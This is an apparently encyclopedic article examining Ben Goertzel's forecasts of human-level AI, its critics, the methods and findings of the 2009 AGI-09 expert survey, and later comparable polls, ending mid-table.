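# Ben Goertzel's forecasts of human-level AI and the AGI-09 expert survey

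## Why did Goertzel's community expect human-level AI within decades?

Ben Goertzel (born 1966) is an American computer scientist who has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could handle the range of intellectual problems that people can, rather than just one task. From the 2000s onward, he and the researchers around his conferences expected human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, within decades, and some expected it within ten years. In 2009, Goertzel, the risk researcher Seth Baum and Goertzel's father Ted, a sociologist, asked 21 people at one of those conferences, AGI-09, when they thought it would come. They published the answers in 2011.

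Some of the group's forecasts are unconditional. Others are estimates of how long the work would take if someone paid for it. If nobody pays, the passing of a year without AGI doesn't disprove a forecast of the second kind.

Most of the profession was far more doubtful. In July 2006, AI researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, a conference held half a century after the field's founding workshop there. In a poll at the conference, 82% of respondents said human-level AI was more than fifty years away or would never come. The figure comes from a table of surveys in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, whose compiler guesses that many of the respondents were not AI experts.

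### A small field and its conferences

The expectation of early success was part of the field's definition. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, gave the name AGI to research "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". Anyone who thought the goal was a century away had little reason to join, so opinions gathered within the group will lean early whatever the truth is. This selection effect affects every forecast below. The name came from a conversation between Goertzel, who needed a title for the book, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. According to Frontier Voices, an online archive of statements by AI leaders, neither knew that a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security had already used the phrase.

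The group's first large meeting was a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006. Goertzel organised it with Bruce Klein, president of Goertzel's company Novamente, whose AI system of the same name combined several methods. Goertzel (2007) thought it was probably the first large meeting between academic AI researchers and radical futurists. Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams of IBM came from the academic and industrial side, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hugo de Garis were among the more outspoken visionaries. Goertzel thought the gap between the camps was small, since many of the academics cared more about superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work. He estimated that about 50 people at an AI conference of 2,000 would now discuss human-level intelligence, whereas five years earlier the big conferences had held no sessions on it. He expected attention and funding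 for such research to revive within five to fifteen years, but this was not a forecast of when AGI would arrive. A yearly conference began in 2008 with AGI-08 in Memphis, which accepted 49 papers.

The organisers had some grounds for optimism. In the preface to the workshop's proceedings, Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Goertzel compared the new papers with an earlier volume written mostly in 2002 and 2003. Several designs that had been abstract sketches now came with mathematics and experiments, and he concluded that the "AGI Winter" was thawing, though he conceded that it was still hard to predict objectively how near the goal was. The blogger LaBlogga (2006) was less impressed, complaining in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* on the workshop's second day that after decades theory still dominated action, and that researchers worked in isolation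 without a common vocabulary.

### What members expected

The workshop closed with a panel entitled "What Are the Bottlenecks, and How Soon to AGI?", the record of which was published as Franklin, de Garis and colleagues' *Panel Discussion* (2006). The eight panellists were Franklin, de Garis, Adams, Goertzel, Eric Baum, Steve Grand, Phil Goetz and Pei Wang, who was building a reasoning system called NARS. Their dates varied widely, from within the next decade to towards the end of the century, according to *How soon to Artificial General Intelligence?*, a blog post about the video by a former AI student at the University of Birmingham. The post doesn't attribute the dates to individual panellists. Even among people attending a workshop on building AGI, then, some had expectations consistent with those of the Dartmouth majority.

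The panellists' list of bottlenecks helps explain the spread of forecasts. They named lack of money, too few researchers, clumsy programming languages and a habit of working on toy problems that could not convince investors. More money might solve most of those. They also said that nobody knew how to build an intelligent machine or could say exactly what the goal was. Forecasters can write a schedule only if they think the first set of obstacles matters more than this ignorance. When someone asked whether the field had become a science, the only panellist to answer said that it hadn't and that it had always been engineering.

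Some people who came to the meetings doubted predictions that human-level AI was near. AGI-09's *Conference Schedule* lists a talk by Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All". Three years later, he and two co-authors argued that belief in the Singularity, a supposed point after which AI smarter than people drives change too fast to foresee, rests on faith rather than evidence.

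Peter Voss, an entrepreneur and a contributor to the book that named the field, was at the other end. Early in 2006, Voss (2006) wrote that AGI would arrive in less than ten years, that his own company projected three to six, and that "No fundamental technology still needs to be invented." He expected machines to then move far ahead of people within months, and he attached no conditions to any of these predictions. The company's window ran from 2009 to 2012 and the wider one closed in early 2016, both without AGI. The forecast rested mainly on the claim that all the pieces already existed, which Voss offered as a conviction, without a test that an outsider could have used to check it.

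Legg's forecast has held up better, partly because he expressed it as a probability distribution. In a post at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but his mean estimate was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036.

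People usually quote Legg's 2009 forecast as an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, which is nearly right. In 2011 Legg described the curve as log-normal, a lopsided shape with a long tail of late dates, and the average of such a curve falls later than its midpoint. If the likeliest date is 15 years away and the average 18, the midpoint is the cube root of 15 × 18², or about 17 years, which gives 2027. The 2009 post therefore implied slightly better than even odds by 2028. Legg stated the even chance explicitly in a 2011 interview, giving 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, assuming no global catastrophe. The 2050 figure is hard to reconcile with the 2009 range, which left only about 5% for everything after 2036. Legg kept the centre of his forecast fixed, but he was evidently less sure of the late end than the 2009 post suggested.

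Legg's forecast was unchanged sixteen years later. In December 2025, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defined this as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. To qualify as minimal AGI, a system must pass a broad suite of human tasks, and teams of people with full access to it must then search for months without finding a weak point. The forecast is still open in December 2026, though the year it gave as most likely has passed. The target is also better defined than the "roughly human level" of 2009, so it is hard to be sure that Legg has been forecasting the same thing throughout.

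His reasons in 2009 were computing power and neuroscience. He thought the brain's system for learning from reward was already fairly well understood and resembled a sensible AGI design. The cortex was harder, and he doubted that neuroscientists would help much with it for at least five years. But he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models strong enough to stand in for it.

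Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI forecasting, raised the sharpest objection in the comments. He asked how Legg could put 90% on an eighteen-year window if others with comparable knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends gave similar estimates, but added that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then pointed to Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and the study of the mind, who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that cognitive science had little to offer AGI. That answer is weak because it dismisses an expert for the school of thought he belongs to.

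### The argument for short timelines

Goertzel made the community's general case in a 2010 essay. He argued that trends in computing favour AGI, and that a dozen well-chosen people, funded for about a decade, might be enough to build it. He also argued that few people had ever worked on general intelligence directly, and that most of those who had either looked for a single principle of intelligence or tried to copy the brain. He used this history to explain away fifty years without success. If hardly anyone has tried, and those few tried the wrong way, then the lack of success is little evidence of how hard the problem is.

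The claim about computing was sound but limited. Legg, who made the same point with a graph of fifty years of supercomputers, predicted that a machine would perform 10^18 operations a second by 2020. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first to reach that speed on the standard benchmark in 2022. But Legg himself acknowledged the argument's limit. He wrote that with computing power no longer the obstacle, the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster machines help with that search, but their speed doesn't tell us how long it will take.

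Goertzel's count of 50 in 2,000 supports his claim that few people worked on general intelligence, and his book with Pennachin opens with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, that "Only a small community has concentrated on general intelligence." Legg suspected that the community was larger than it looked, because most of the AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers for fear of looking like cranks. There had also been serious attempts, including Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver in the 1950s and Cyc, a project for which Douglas Lenat began coding common-sense knowledge by hand in 1984. Goertzel himself said that little work was done on practical, self-reflective AGI because it was harder than either narrow AI or the pure mathematics of general intelligence. If he was right, the small number of researchers is not evidence that the problem is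 easy.

The preference for an integrative design, one that joins several techniques, rested on an idea that Nick Cassimatis stated in the workshop proceedings: most features of human-level intelligence can already be found in some existing algorithm, but no single algorithm has them all. On that view, the remaining work is to combine the algorithms. A majority of those surveyed at AGI-09 shared this view, but there was little evidence for it. In one experiment in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, researchers taught Novamente to play fetch in a simulated world, deliberately using only the system's logical reasoning and some simple pattern-finding. That was a reasonable way to study one part of the system, but it could not show that the parts together would produce a mind. According to another chapter in the same book, nobody can derive the behaviour of a complex system from the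 rules of its pieces. If so, a design may look complete on paper and still fail when assembled. The leading AI systems of the 2020s also weaken this part of the argument, because they grew mainly from one family of techniques, large neural networks, trained on ever more data.

Goertzel's forecast about a dozen people and a decade is conditional and hedged ("might be enough"), so nothing that has happened strictly refutes it, but his peers gave some reason to doubt it. Respondents to the AGI-09 survey, reported in *How long until human-level AI?*, were sceptical that massive funding would do much, especially if it went to a few approaches. A dozen salaries are not massive funding, but Goertzel's plan does concentrate money on a single design, the arrangement they liked least. A small team can also be well chosen only if somebody already knows which design will work. Voss had a company and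 a schedule of three to six years, but the company did not reach human-level AI. The laboratories that have since come closest employ far more than a dozen people and spend billions of dollars.

### McDermott and Deutsch

People outside the community debated the argument in two exchanges. In one, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known proponent of the Singularity, argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that computing trends and brain scanning would bring human-level machines by 2029. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, criticized the book in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). He wrote that Kurzweil had not proved that any such event was imminent, that scanning a brain into a computer would teach us nothing about how intelligence works, and that machines could not improve themselves without limit.

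Goertzel replied in the same journal, *Artificial Intelligence*, with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He conceded a good deal, writing that Kurzweil was too confident and should have attached ranges of uncertainty to his dates. Because the question was so uncertain, Goertzel preferred to lay out scenarios, which included dead ends, steady progress and a Singularity. He described Kurzweil's brain-scanning route as one in which researchers first build a working emulation and then learn how it works by studying it. He also proposed another route, in which programs could control talking parrots or babies in an online world such as Second Life and learn language from thousands of human users, possibly well before anyone emulated a brain. McDermott's doubt about scanning does not apply to this route, but the route does not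 supply the missing proof either, and Goertzel did not claim that it did. He concluded that AGI would be difficult and might be achievable "within our lifetimes".

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, raised a deeper objection in 2012. He had no doubt that AGI was possible, since the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical process, including a brain. But he thought building it would require a breakthrough in philosophy. He argued that nobody understands how people create new explanations, and that programmers cannot write a program for an ability they cannot describe, even with faster hardware or better pattern-finding. If he is right, the integrative design has no suitable components to combine, and ten years of funding would go to the wrong work.

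Goertzel answered the same year that the causes were more ordinary: weak hardware, little money, and the difficulty of getting many components to work together. He expected the benefits to appear only once the components did so, which meant a half-finished system might show little promise. This would explain the lack of impressive results, but it also made his position hard to test, because a nearly complete design could look the same from outside as one that would never work. The 2006 panellists had listed this problem among their bottlenecks. Machine learning has since advanced a very long way without a new theory of explanation, which counts against Deutsch. It only partly supports Goertzel, who was right that the field needed better hardware and more money but expected them to benefit a different kind of machine.

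## What dates has Goertzel given, and how have they held up?

Goertzel was missing his own schedules before he gave the dates that people now quote. In early 1998 he and five co-founders were running Webmind on a few months' seed money, aiming to build and sell the world's first truly intelligent program. The company closed on 2 April 2001. A week later, in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) recalled that before long "creating real machine intelligence was taking longer than I'd initially projected". He had come from academic theory and had built only simple prototypes, and he found that a large program raised hard engineering problems of its own. He didn't give his original projection, so the length of the delay is unknown. He later explained other missed dates mostly in terms of money and effort.

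The table lists Goertzel's main dated forecasts from 2006 on. Where he gave a number of years, the target is the date of the statement plus that number.

| Statement | Target | What he forecast | Condition | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 talk | 2016 | A positive Singularity | "If we really, really try" | Expired |
| Talk published early 2007 | About 2012 | AGI from Novamente | Enough funding, and everything going right | Expired |
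| Same talk | 2020 | Powerful AGI by computer science methods | A concerted effort to fund the field | Expired |
| Same talk | About 2040 | AGI by copying the brain | No other route gets there first | Open |
| 2009 talk | 2016 | A positive Singularity | As in 2006 | Expired |
| 2010 essay | About 2020 | AGI | A dozen well-chosen people with about ten years' funding | Expired |
| OpenCog road map (undated) | 2019–2021 | "Full-On Human Level AGI" | A project plan, so it assumes that the work gets done | Expired |
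| July 2019 interview | 2024–2049 | Human-level AGI | None | Open |
| Early 2024 interview | 2027–2032 | AGI equal to a very smart person | None | Open |
| March 2024 talk | 2029 or 2030, perhaps 2027 | Human-level AGI | None | Open |
| Same talk | A few years after AGI | Radically superhuman AGI | AGI does not slow its own development | Open |
| Autumn 2024 interview | 2027–2029 | Human-level AGI | None | Open |
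| January 2026 article | 2027–28 | Human-level AGI | None | Open |
| 2026 interview | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | Human-level AGI | None | Open |
| Same interview | 6 to 12 months after AGI | Significantly superhuman AGI | AGI comes first | Open |

Every target date that has passed comes from a conditional forecast or a project plan. The unconditional forecasts of AGI in the table were all made in 2019 or later, and none has reached its target date. It is therefore too early to judge Goertzel's predictions of when AGI would happen, as opposed to when he thought it could.

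### "If we really, really try"

The best known of these forecasts is the title of a 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". Goertzel brought it up again at the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to a live report by The New Atlantis (2009), he told the audience that he now had just seven years left and that the project needed money and C++ programmers.

Counting down from ten years to seven makes sense only if people were making a real effort to build human-level AI during the three years in between. Goertzel didn't think they were. In his talk *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI* (2007), published early that year, he said that nobody was making a concerted effort to fund the field. If he meant ten years of real effort, all ten still remained in 2009. His 2010 essay, which asked for about a decade of funding, in effect reset the forecast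 to ten years. He was using the same number as a calendar date in one place and as an amount of work in another.

In his 2007 talk, Goertzel was franker about how he arrived at his dates. He began by saying that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and that even Microsoft couldn't say how long the next version of Windows would take. He then proposed 2020 for AGI by computer science methods, a number he said was "not quite out of a hat" and had a nice ring to it. He claimed only that powerful AGI "could quite possibly" arrive by then. He expected copying the brain to take until around 2040, because neuroscientists did not understand higher thought at all. He considered that route safer, since a machine that does what a brain does ought to think. Computer science could be much faster, he said, but the designs might fail or the designers might not be clever enough.

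Goertzel said Novamente might reach human-level AI in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right". His team had by then written about 40% of the system. It had been a spare-time project since 2001, and three people had only recently started on it full time. The 40% figure is a weak measure of how near the goal was, because Goertzel expected the main benefits to appear only when the components worked together. OpenCog, the open-source project that grew out of Novamente, later had a public road map with full human-level AGI as its milestone for 2019 to 2021.

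### Scoring a forecast whose condition failed

A conditional forecast works like a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails. Suppose Goertzel says that AGI will arrive by 2016 if people really try. If they try, he wins or loses depending on whether it arrives by then, and if they don't, the bet is void.

The same rule applies to forecasts with probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who in 2006 gave AGI by 2016 an unconditional 70% chance scores 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. If the 70% was conditional on full funding, the forecast gets no score.

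Counting the void forecast as correct would be too generous. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and by that standard Goertzel was right about 2016. The same standard would count as correct any promise to cure old age by 2016 given enough money, as long as the money never came. Because its condition was not met, Goertzel's forecast shouldn't be held against him, but it is also no evidence that he is good at forecasting.

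Goertzel's conditions were also too loose for anyone to check. He gave no figure for "enough funding". "Everything went right" was even harder to check, because something goes wrong in any failed project, so even a fully funded Novamente that produced nothing would not have contradicted him. An outsider could have tested the claim if Goertzel had named a sum and its recipient and listed what the system should be able to do after each year.

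A conditional forecast is also very weak evidence of what its author expects. Someone in 2006 might have thought that full funding had a 5% chance of coming, and that AGI by 2016 had a 60% chance with it and a 2% chance without it. The overall probability would then be 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, since Goertzel gave none. But a person with those beliefs could give the ten-year talk sincerely and still be fairly sure that 2016 would pass without AGI.

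Goertzel's own defence is similar. In the first half of 2026 the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, suggested that Goertzel had been about a decade early. Goertzel pointed to the "if" in the talk's title and said that the species certainly hadn't tried. "What I was trying to say then is we should be really trying." On this account ten years was a goal, and the talk was more an appeal for effort than a prediction. That is a fair reading of the title, and it fits the 2009 request for money and programmers. It fits the countdown less well, because the years remaining shouldn't fall if nobody has started the work.

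Shapira then asked how Kurzweil had known that people would try just hard enough for 2029. Goertzel answered that Kurzweil's curves already included people's habit of paying for a technology only once it has proved itself. But if past data showed that habit, Goertzel could have foreseen in 2006 that his condition would probably not be met. He also said that he had agreed with Kurzweil about 2029 at the time. If so, he held two forecasts, 2029 for what would happen and an earlier date for what could happen with enough money. But he didn't separate them in the 2007 talk, where he introduced his dates as a "potshot" at Kurzweil's predictions.

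Goertzel's old forecast may still be tested. He told Shapira that the people with the resources began to try in earnest only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ten years from then is late 2032. But he originally asked for money for designs like his own, and most of the money has gone to large language models, which he doesn't expect to reach AGI by themselves. If 2032 passes without AGI, he could say that the world tried the wrong thing, unless it had been stated beforehand which spending counts.

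### How far the date has moved

By 2019 Goertzel had stopped giving ten years as his estimate. In an episode of The Jim Rutt Show released on 15 July 2019, he said his stock answer had recently been five to thirty years. He noted that other researchers' estimates had come down a great deal over the previous decade and that the trend was "in the direction of me". He was right about the profession, but his own dates had moved later. His earliest was now 2024, which was later than every computer science date he had given in 2006 and 2007.

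The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3* records a shorter-term forecast from the same conversation. Goertzel expected neural networks in their then-current form to stall, and systems combining them with symbolic reasoning to be very big in three or four years, that is, in 2022 or 2023. Large language models took off in those years. Goertzel now points out that the best coding and mathematics systems pair a language model with tools such as program interpreters and proof checkers, so the combination he wanted did arrive, but later than he predicted and without neural networks stalling first.

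Goertzel gave more definite dates in 2024. In *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he told Koetsier that AGI was three to eight years away, defining it as "the general intelligence of a really smart human on their best day". At a summit in Panama City on 1 March, he said AGI would most likely arrive in 2029 or 2030 but could arrive in 2027, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. That autumn, he said it was three to five years away in TechRadar's *'Well the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad'*.

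Between early 2007 and March 2024, Goertzel's central date moved from 2020 to 2029 or 2030, so it went from thirteen years away to five or six. Over those seventeen years, his forecast slipped by nine or ten years, or a little over half a year per year. The forecast for a technology that is always twenty years away slips by a full year every year. If Goertzel's kept slipping at the same rate, the predicted date would arrive between about 2035 and 2039.

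Two forecasts are too few to show a trend, and these two are not directly comparable. Only the 2020 date depended on funding, so some of the apparent slip is the difference between what Goertzel thought money could achieve and what he expected to happen. If he did agree with Kurzweil in 2005, his unconditional date has hardly moved in twenty years. The wording also changed, from a year by which AGI was quite possible to the years in which it was most likely. The slip has not continued since 2024. In January 2026 his best guess was 2027–28, and a few months later he told Shapira that 2029 was still a good estimate.

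### Novella's objections

Goertzel gave three reasons for the dates he gave in Panama: Kurzweil's projections, the rapid improvement of language models, and his own work on OpenCog Hyperon, a successor to OpenCog that joins several kinds of AI in one system. Kurzweil's projections account for the particular years. *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029* (Felton, 2024) reported that Goertzel expected a single computer to have roughly the processing power of a human brain by 2029 or 2030. This hardware forecast gives a date for AGI only if the software is also ready by then.

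Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and scepticism, replied within a week in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024). He treated the first two reasons as a single argument, that fast growth will continue, and he didn't accept it. He pointed out that airliners have not become faster in fifty years and that the hydrogen economy people expected twenty years ago never came. He argued that each technology needs its own analysis, and that even a good analysis holds only for a while. He was right that exponential growth is not a law, but AI has not stalled in the two and a half years since, so events have so far favoured Goertzel on this point.

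Novella took the third reason more seriously, because he thought the brain also works by linking specialised parts. But he objected that nobody knows whether linked narrow systems would become a general intelligence or just go on "working in parallel". The integrative design had the same gap in 2006, and Hyperon has not closed it. Novella weakened his objection by also citing our ignorance of how brains produce sentience, since Goertzel's definition of AGI concerns what a machine can do and doesn't require sentience.

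Goertzel had conceded in the talk that he could be wrong and that AGI might need "a quantum computer with a million qubits or something". Novella called this "a pretty damning admission" and took it to mean that the extrapolations counted for very little. That is too harsh, since any honest forecaster allows for being wrong. Goertzel's forecast is weak because he didn't say how likely he thought he was to be wrong. Novella's own guess of twenty to thirty years, or about 2044 to 2054, has no calculation behind it either.

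They also disagreed about what follows AGI. Goertzel expected a machine that could rewrite its own code to become superintelligent quickly, whereas Novella thought hardware and training data would hold it back. In 2026 Goertzel argued that an AGI could make its software ten to a hundred times more efficient on existing machines, and then gain as much again from better chips within another year or two. If his estimates are right, this answers Novella's objection about hardware but not the one about training data.

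### The dates still open

Goertzel has not loosened his definition of AGI to make his forecasts come true sooner. When OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro in August 2025, he praised it as a remarkable technical achievement but said it was not AGI, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI*. He had already told Koetsier that AI might make 80% to 95% of human jobs obsolete without being AGI, a possibility he hadn't foreseen, so by his standard even job losses on that scale would not by themselves fulfill his forecasts.

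In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, published in January 2026, Goertzel (2026) called AGI that year "possible, not probable". He also made a forecast that is much easier to score, that AI would contribute to long-unsolved problems in mathematics during 2026, possibly including the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of them in September, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says an internal model generated the proof and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then formalised and verified it. If the proof survives independent scrutiny, Goertzel's forecast will have come true within nine months.

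Whether AGI has arrived is disputed. That same month, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived" with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. The AGI Society pointed out that neither executive had specified a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted one. Goertzel leads the society, so it is not a neutral judge of his forecasts, but it is correct on this point. If Huang is right, Goertzel's 2024 forecast was slightly too cautious, because AGI arrived a few months before the earliest year he gave.

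If Huang is wrong, Goertzel's January 2026 best guess expires at the end of 2028, and his range of three to eight years ends in early 2032. His forecast for copying the brain runs until about 2040, and the wide range he gave in 2019 ends in 2049. Goertzel put no probability on any of these ranges, so a miss would count against him, but by an unknown amount. Legg gave a 90% range ending in 2036, so the penalty for a miss could be calculated.

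## What did the AGI-09 survey ask and find, and how far can it be trusted?

Respondents to the AGI-09 survey estimated when AI would reach four milestones, first at the existing level of funding and then assuming $100 billion a year of new money. Goertzel often did not separate these two kinds of forecast. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) presented the highlights in *h+ Magazine*, and the full paper, *How long until human-level AI?*, appeared in January 2011.

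### The questionnaire

Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics in AI or related fields, including six PhD students. Six others led research at independent AI or information technology organisations. Two were researchers at large corporations, one was a senior administrator at a non-profit and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. Müller and Bostrom report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that respondents answered on paper and not anonymously, though the survey's published charts identify them only by number.

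The survey used expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities when data are lacking. Baum and the Goertzels adapted their questionnaire mainly from one that Morgan, Adams and Keith had used in 2006 to ask scientists how strongly airborne particles affect the climate. Those scientists could measure the particles, but nobody at AGI-09 had ever studied a human-level AI, so careful questions could bring out their opinions but not make up for the missing data.

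The first milestone was the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass as a person. The others were solving problems as well as a third grader (about nine years old), doing Nobel Prize-quality science, and going beyond the human level. For each milestone, respondents gave a best guess and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of success. They did this for two levels of funding, so a complete form had forty dates.

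A forecaster's best guess can differ from their midpoint, the year by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Legg's most likely year for AGI, for example, was about two years earlier than his midpoint. But according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, only one of the 21 respondents seems to have meant something other than the midpoint by their best guess.

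### The dates

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, reprinted most of the medians, the middle answers in order of date, when they ran a similar poll two years later:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade ability | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

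*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives 2045 as the median date for superhuman intelligence. The typical respondent was much less sure of the timing than Legg, who gave a 90% probability to a window of eighteen years. The median 10% and 90% dates for the Turing test are 55 years apart.

The respondents also differed widely from one another. *h+ Magazine* charted their best guesses without new funding, and several readers published counts from the chart. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a blog post with the same title as the article, Nader Elhefnawy counted 15 of the 21 respondents as expecting a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. He counted 11 who expected superhuman AI by the 2040s and nine who answered "never". Seven, a third of the group, expected Nobel-quality science from AI by the 2020s. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a post on the news site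 Slashdot, destinyland also counted seven who expected Nobel-quality science within twenty years, and five who expected superhuman AI in that time.

One of the respondents blogged about the chart too, under the same title, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). He reported that 42% expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years and 38% expected third-grade ability in that time, which comes to nine and eight people.

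These counts are consistent with the paper's medians. The median of 21 answers is the eleventh, so if eleven people expected superhuman AI by the 2040s, a median of 2045 fits. But the counts are not all consistent with each other. Elhefnawy calls the seven Nobel answers the second most popular choice on the chart, which can't be right if nine and eight people chose the same decade for the other two milestones. At least one of the bloggers misread something, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

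If the counts are roughly right, two of the medians are fragile. If one of the eleven people who expected superhuman AI by the 2040s had answered "never" instead, the median would have moved past the 2040s. For the Turing test, a median of 2040 means that at most ten people chose an earlier year. If nine of them chose the 2020s, at most one chose the 2030s, and the group was split between people who expected success within about twenty years and people who thought it would take at least thirty.

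### Which milestone comes first?

In the median estimates, AI would reach third-grade ability first, then pass the Turing test, then do Nobel-quality science. Many respondents would have disagreed with that order. They agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the other three milestones.

Several respondents thought the Turing test might be harder for a machine than Nobel-quality science, which somewhat surprised Baum and the Goertzels, since a child learns to hold a conversation long before anyone wins a Nobel Prize. To pass as a person, a machine must hide whatever it does better than people and imitate their irrationality and emotions, none of which helps it do science. The respondent who blogged made this argument in the survey and added that there was no good reason to pay for such a skill. Another respondent expected the third-grade milestone first because better language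 processing might let a machine pass the exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child."

Part of the disagreement was about what the Turing test is. Only some respondents asked, and the organisers told them aloud to think of an hour-long conversation rather than a five-minute one, because a chatbot might pass the short version by trickery. The blogger had pictured judges who knew enough psychology, brain science and AI to catch a machine quickly, while someone else may have pictured a friendly chat. Müller and Bostrom think the survey treated the test as covering all intelligent human behaviour, but AI Impacts thinks its designers had ordinary social conversation in mind. These are very different tests, so the Turing test dates are harder to interpret than the exact years suggest.

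### Money, designs and danger

The promise of $100 billion a year moved the predicted dates by only a few years. Some respondents thought it would slow the field down because scholars would turn to administration and making money, and one feared that it would cause corruption and suppress dissent. Many thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people, which funding can't produce on demand. Others pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large, well-funded government programme of the 1980s that followed one paradigm and failed. If the respondents were right, Goertzel's early dates would probably have passed without AGI even with full funding.

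Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts very likely sincere, since the people expressing them would gain most from a large increase in funding. This argument is only partly convincing, because several respondents recommended modest grants to many groups with different approaches, which would suit a small group better than a crash programme run by a rival. A typing error also put $1 billion instead of $100 billion on some forms, so part of the small effect may come from people who were considering a hundredth of the intended sum.

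The blogger found $100 billion excessive but still believed in funding. He thought two to four billion dollars over ten years would almost certainly produce human-level AGI if the project started many teams with $10 million to $30 million each and then shifted money to those with the best results.

Asked about technical approaches, a strong majority of respondents favoured an integrative design. Probability theory was the most popular of the specific methods but drew only a few supporters. The form listed seven separate methods and described the integrative design as a combination of "multiple paradigms", so anyone who thought that two of the methods mattered, or who wasn't sure, had a reason to choose it. The result is therefore weak evidence that respondents would have backed Novamente, Goertzel's own integrative design.

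The survey also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four people put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers, and the rest disagreed about which would be most dangerous. Some worried about the machine and others about the people controlling it. One respondent predicted that within thirty years computers would do virtually all the intellectual work of trained people "for pennies an hour", eliminating most well-paid jobs.

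People who expected AGI soon were no more likely to think it safe. In Müller and Bostrom's later survey, people who had attended AGI conferences put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, compared with 8% among the most-cited AI authors. The conference attendees also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome.

### What 21 answers can show

Even a perfect random sample of 21 would leave wide uncertainty. In such a sample, the median of the whole population lies between the sixth-earliest and the sixth-latest answer about 97% of the time. By the bloggers' counts, that range for the Turing test runs from the 2020s to some time after 2049. So the survey could not have shown whether the field expected success in 2028 or in 2050.

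The sample was also not random. Nobody knows how many people declined to take part, so it is impossible to tell whether sceptics at the conference avoided the survey. Sceptics who did take part had to give their doubts under their own names to Goertzel, who led the field and was trying to raise money for it. This probably pushed answers towards earlier dates, although if nine people really did answer "never" for superhuman AI, many respondents were willing to disagree with him.

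The larger problem is that the conference's attendees were, as AI Impacts puts it, "probably highly selected for being optimistic", which is hard to dispute given the field's short-term goal. The survey can't measure the size of this selection effect, but other polls from the same years give some idea.

### Other surveys of the time

Bruce Klein posted a single question online in 2007 and received 888 answers. Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at a machine intelligence conference in Oxford in January 2011, and about 41% responded. Later that year, Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed AGI-11 attendees, and Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 of more than 200 replied. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, including attendees of the 2012 AGI conference and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The table compares these surveys with AGI-09 and the 2006 AI@50 poll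 at Dartmouth.

| Survey | Answers | Target | Result |
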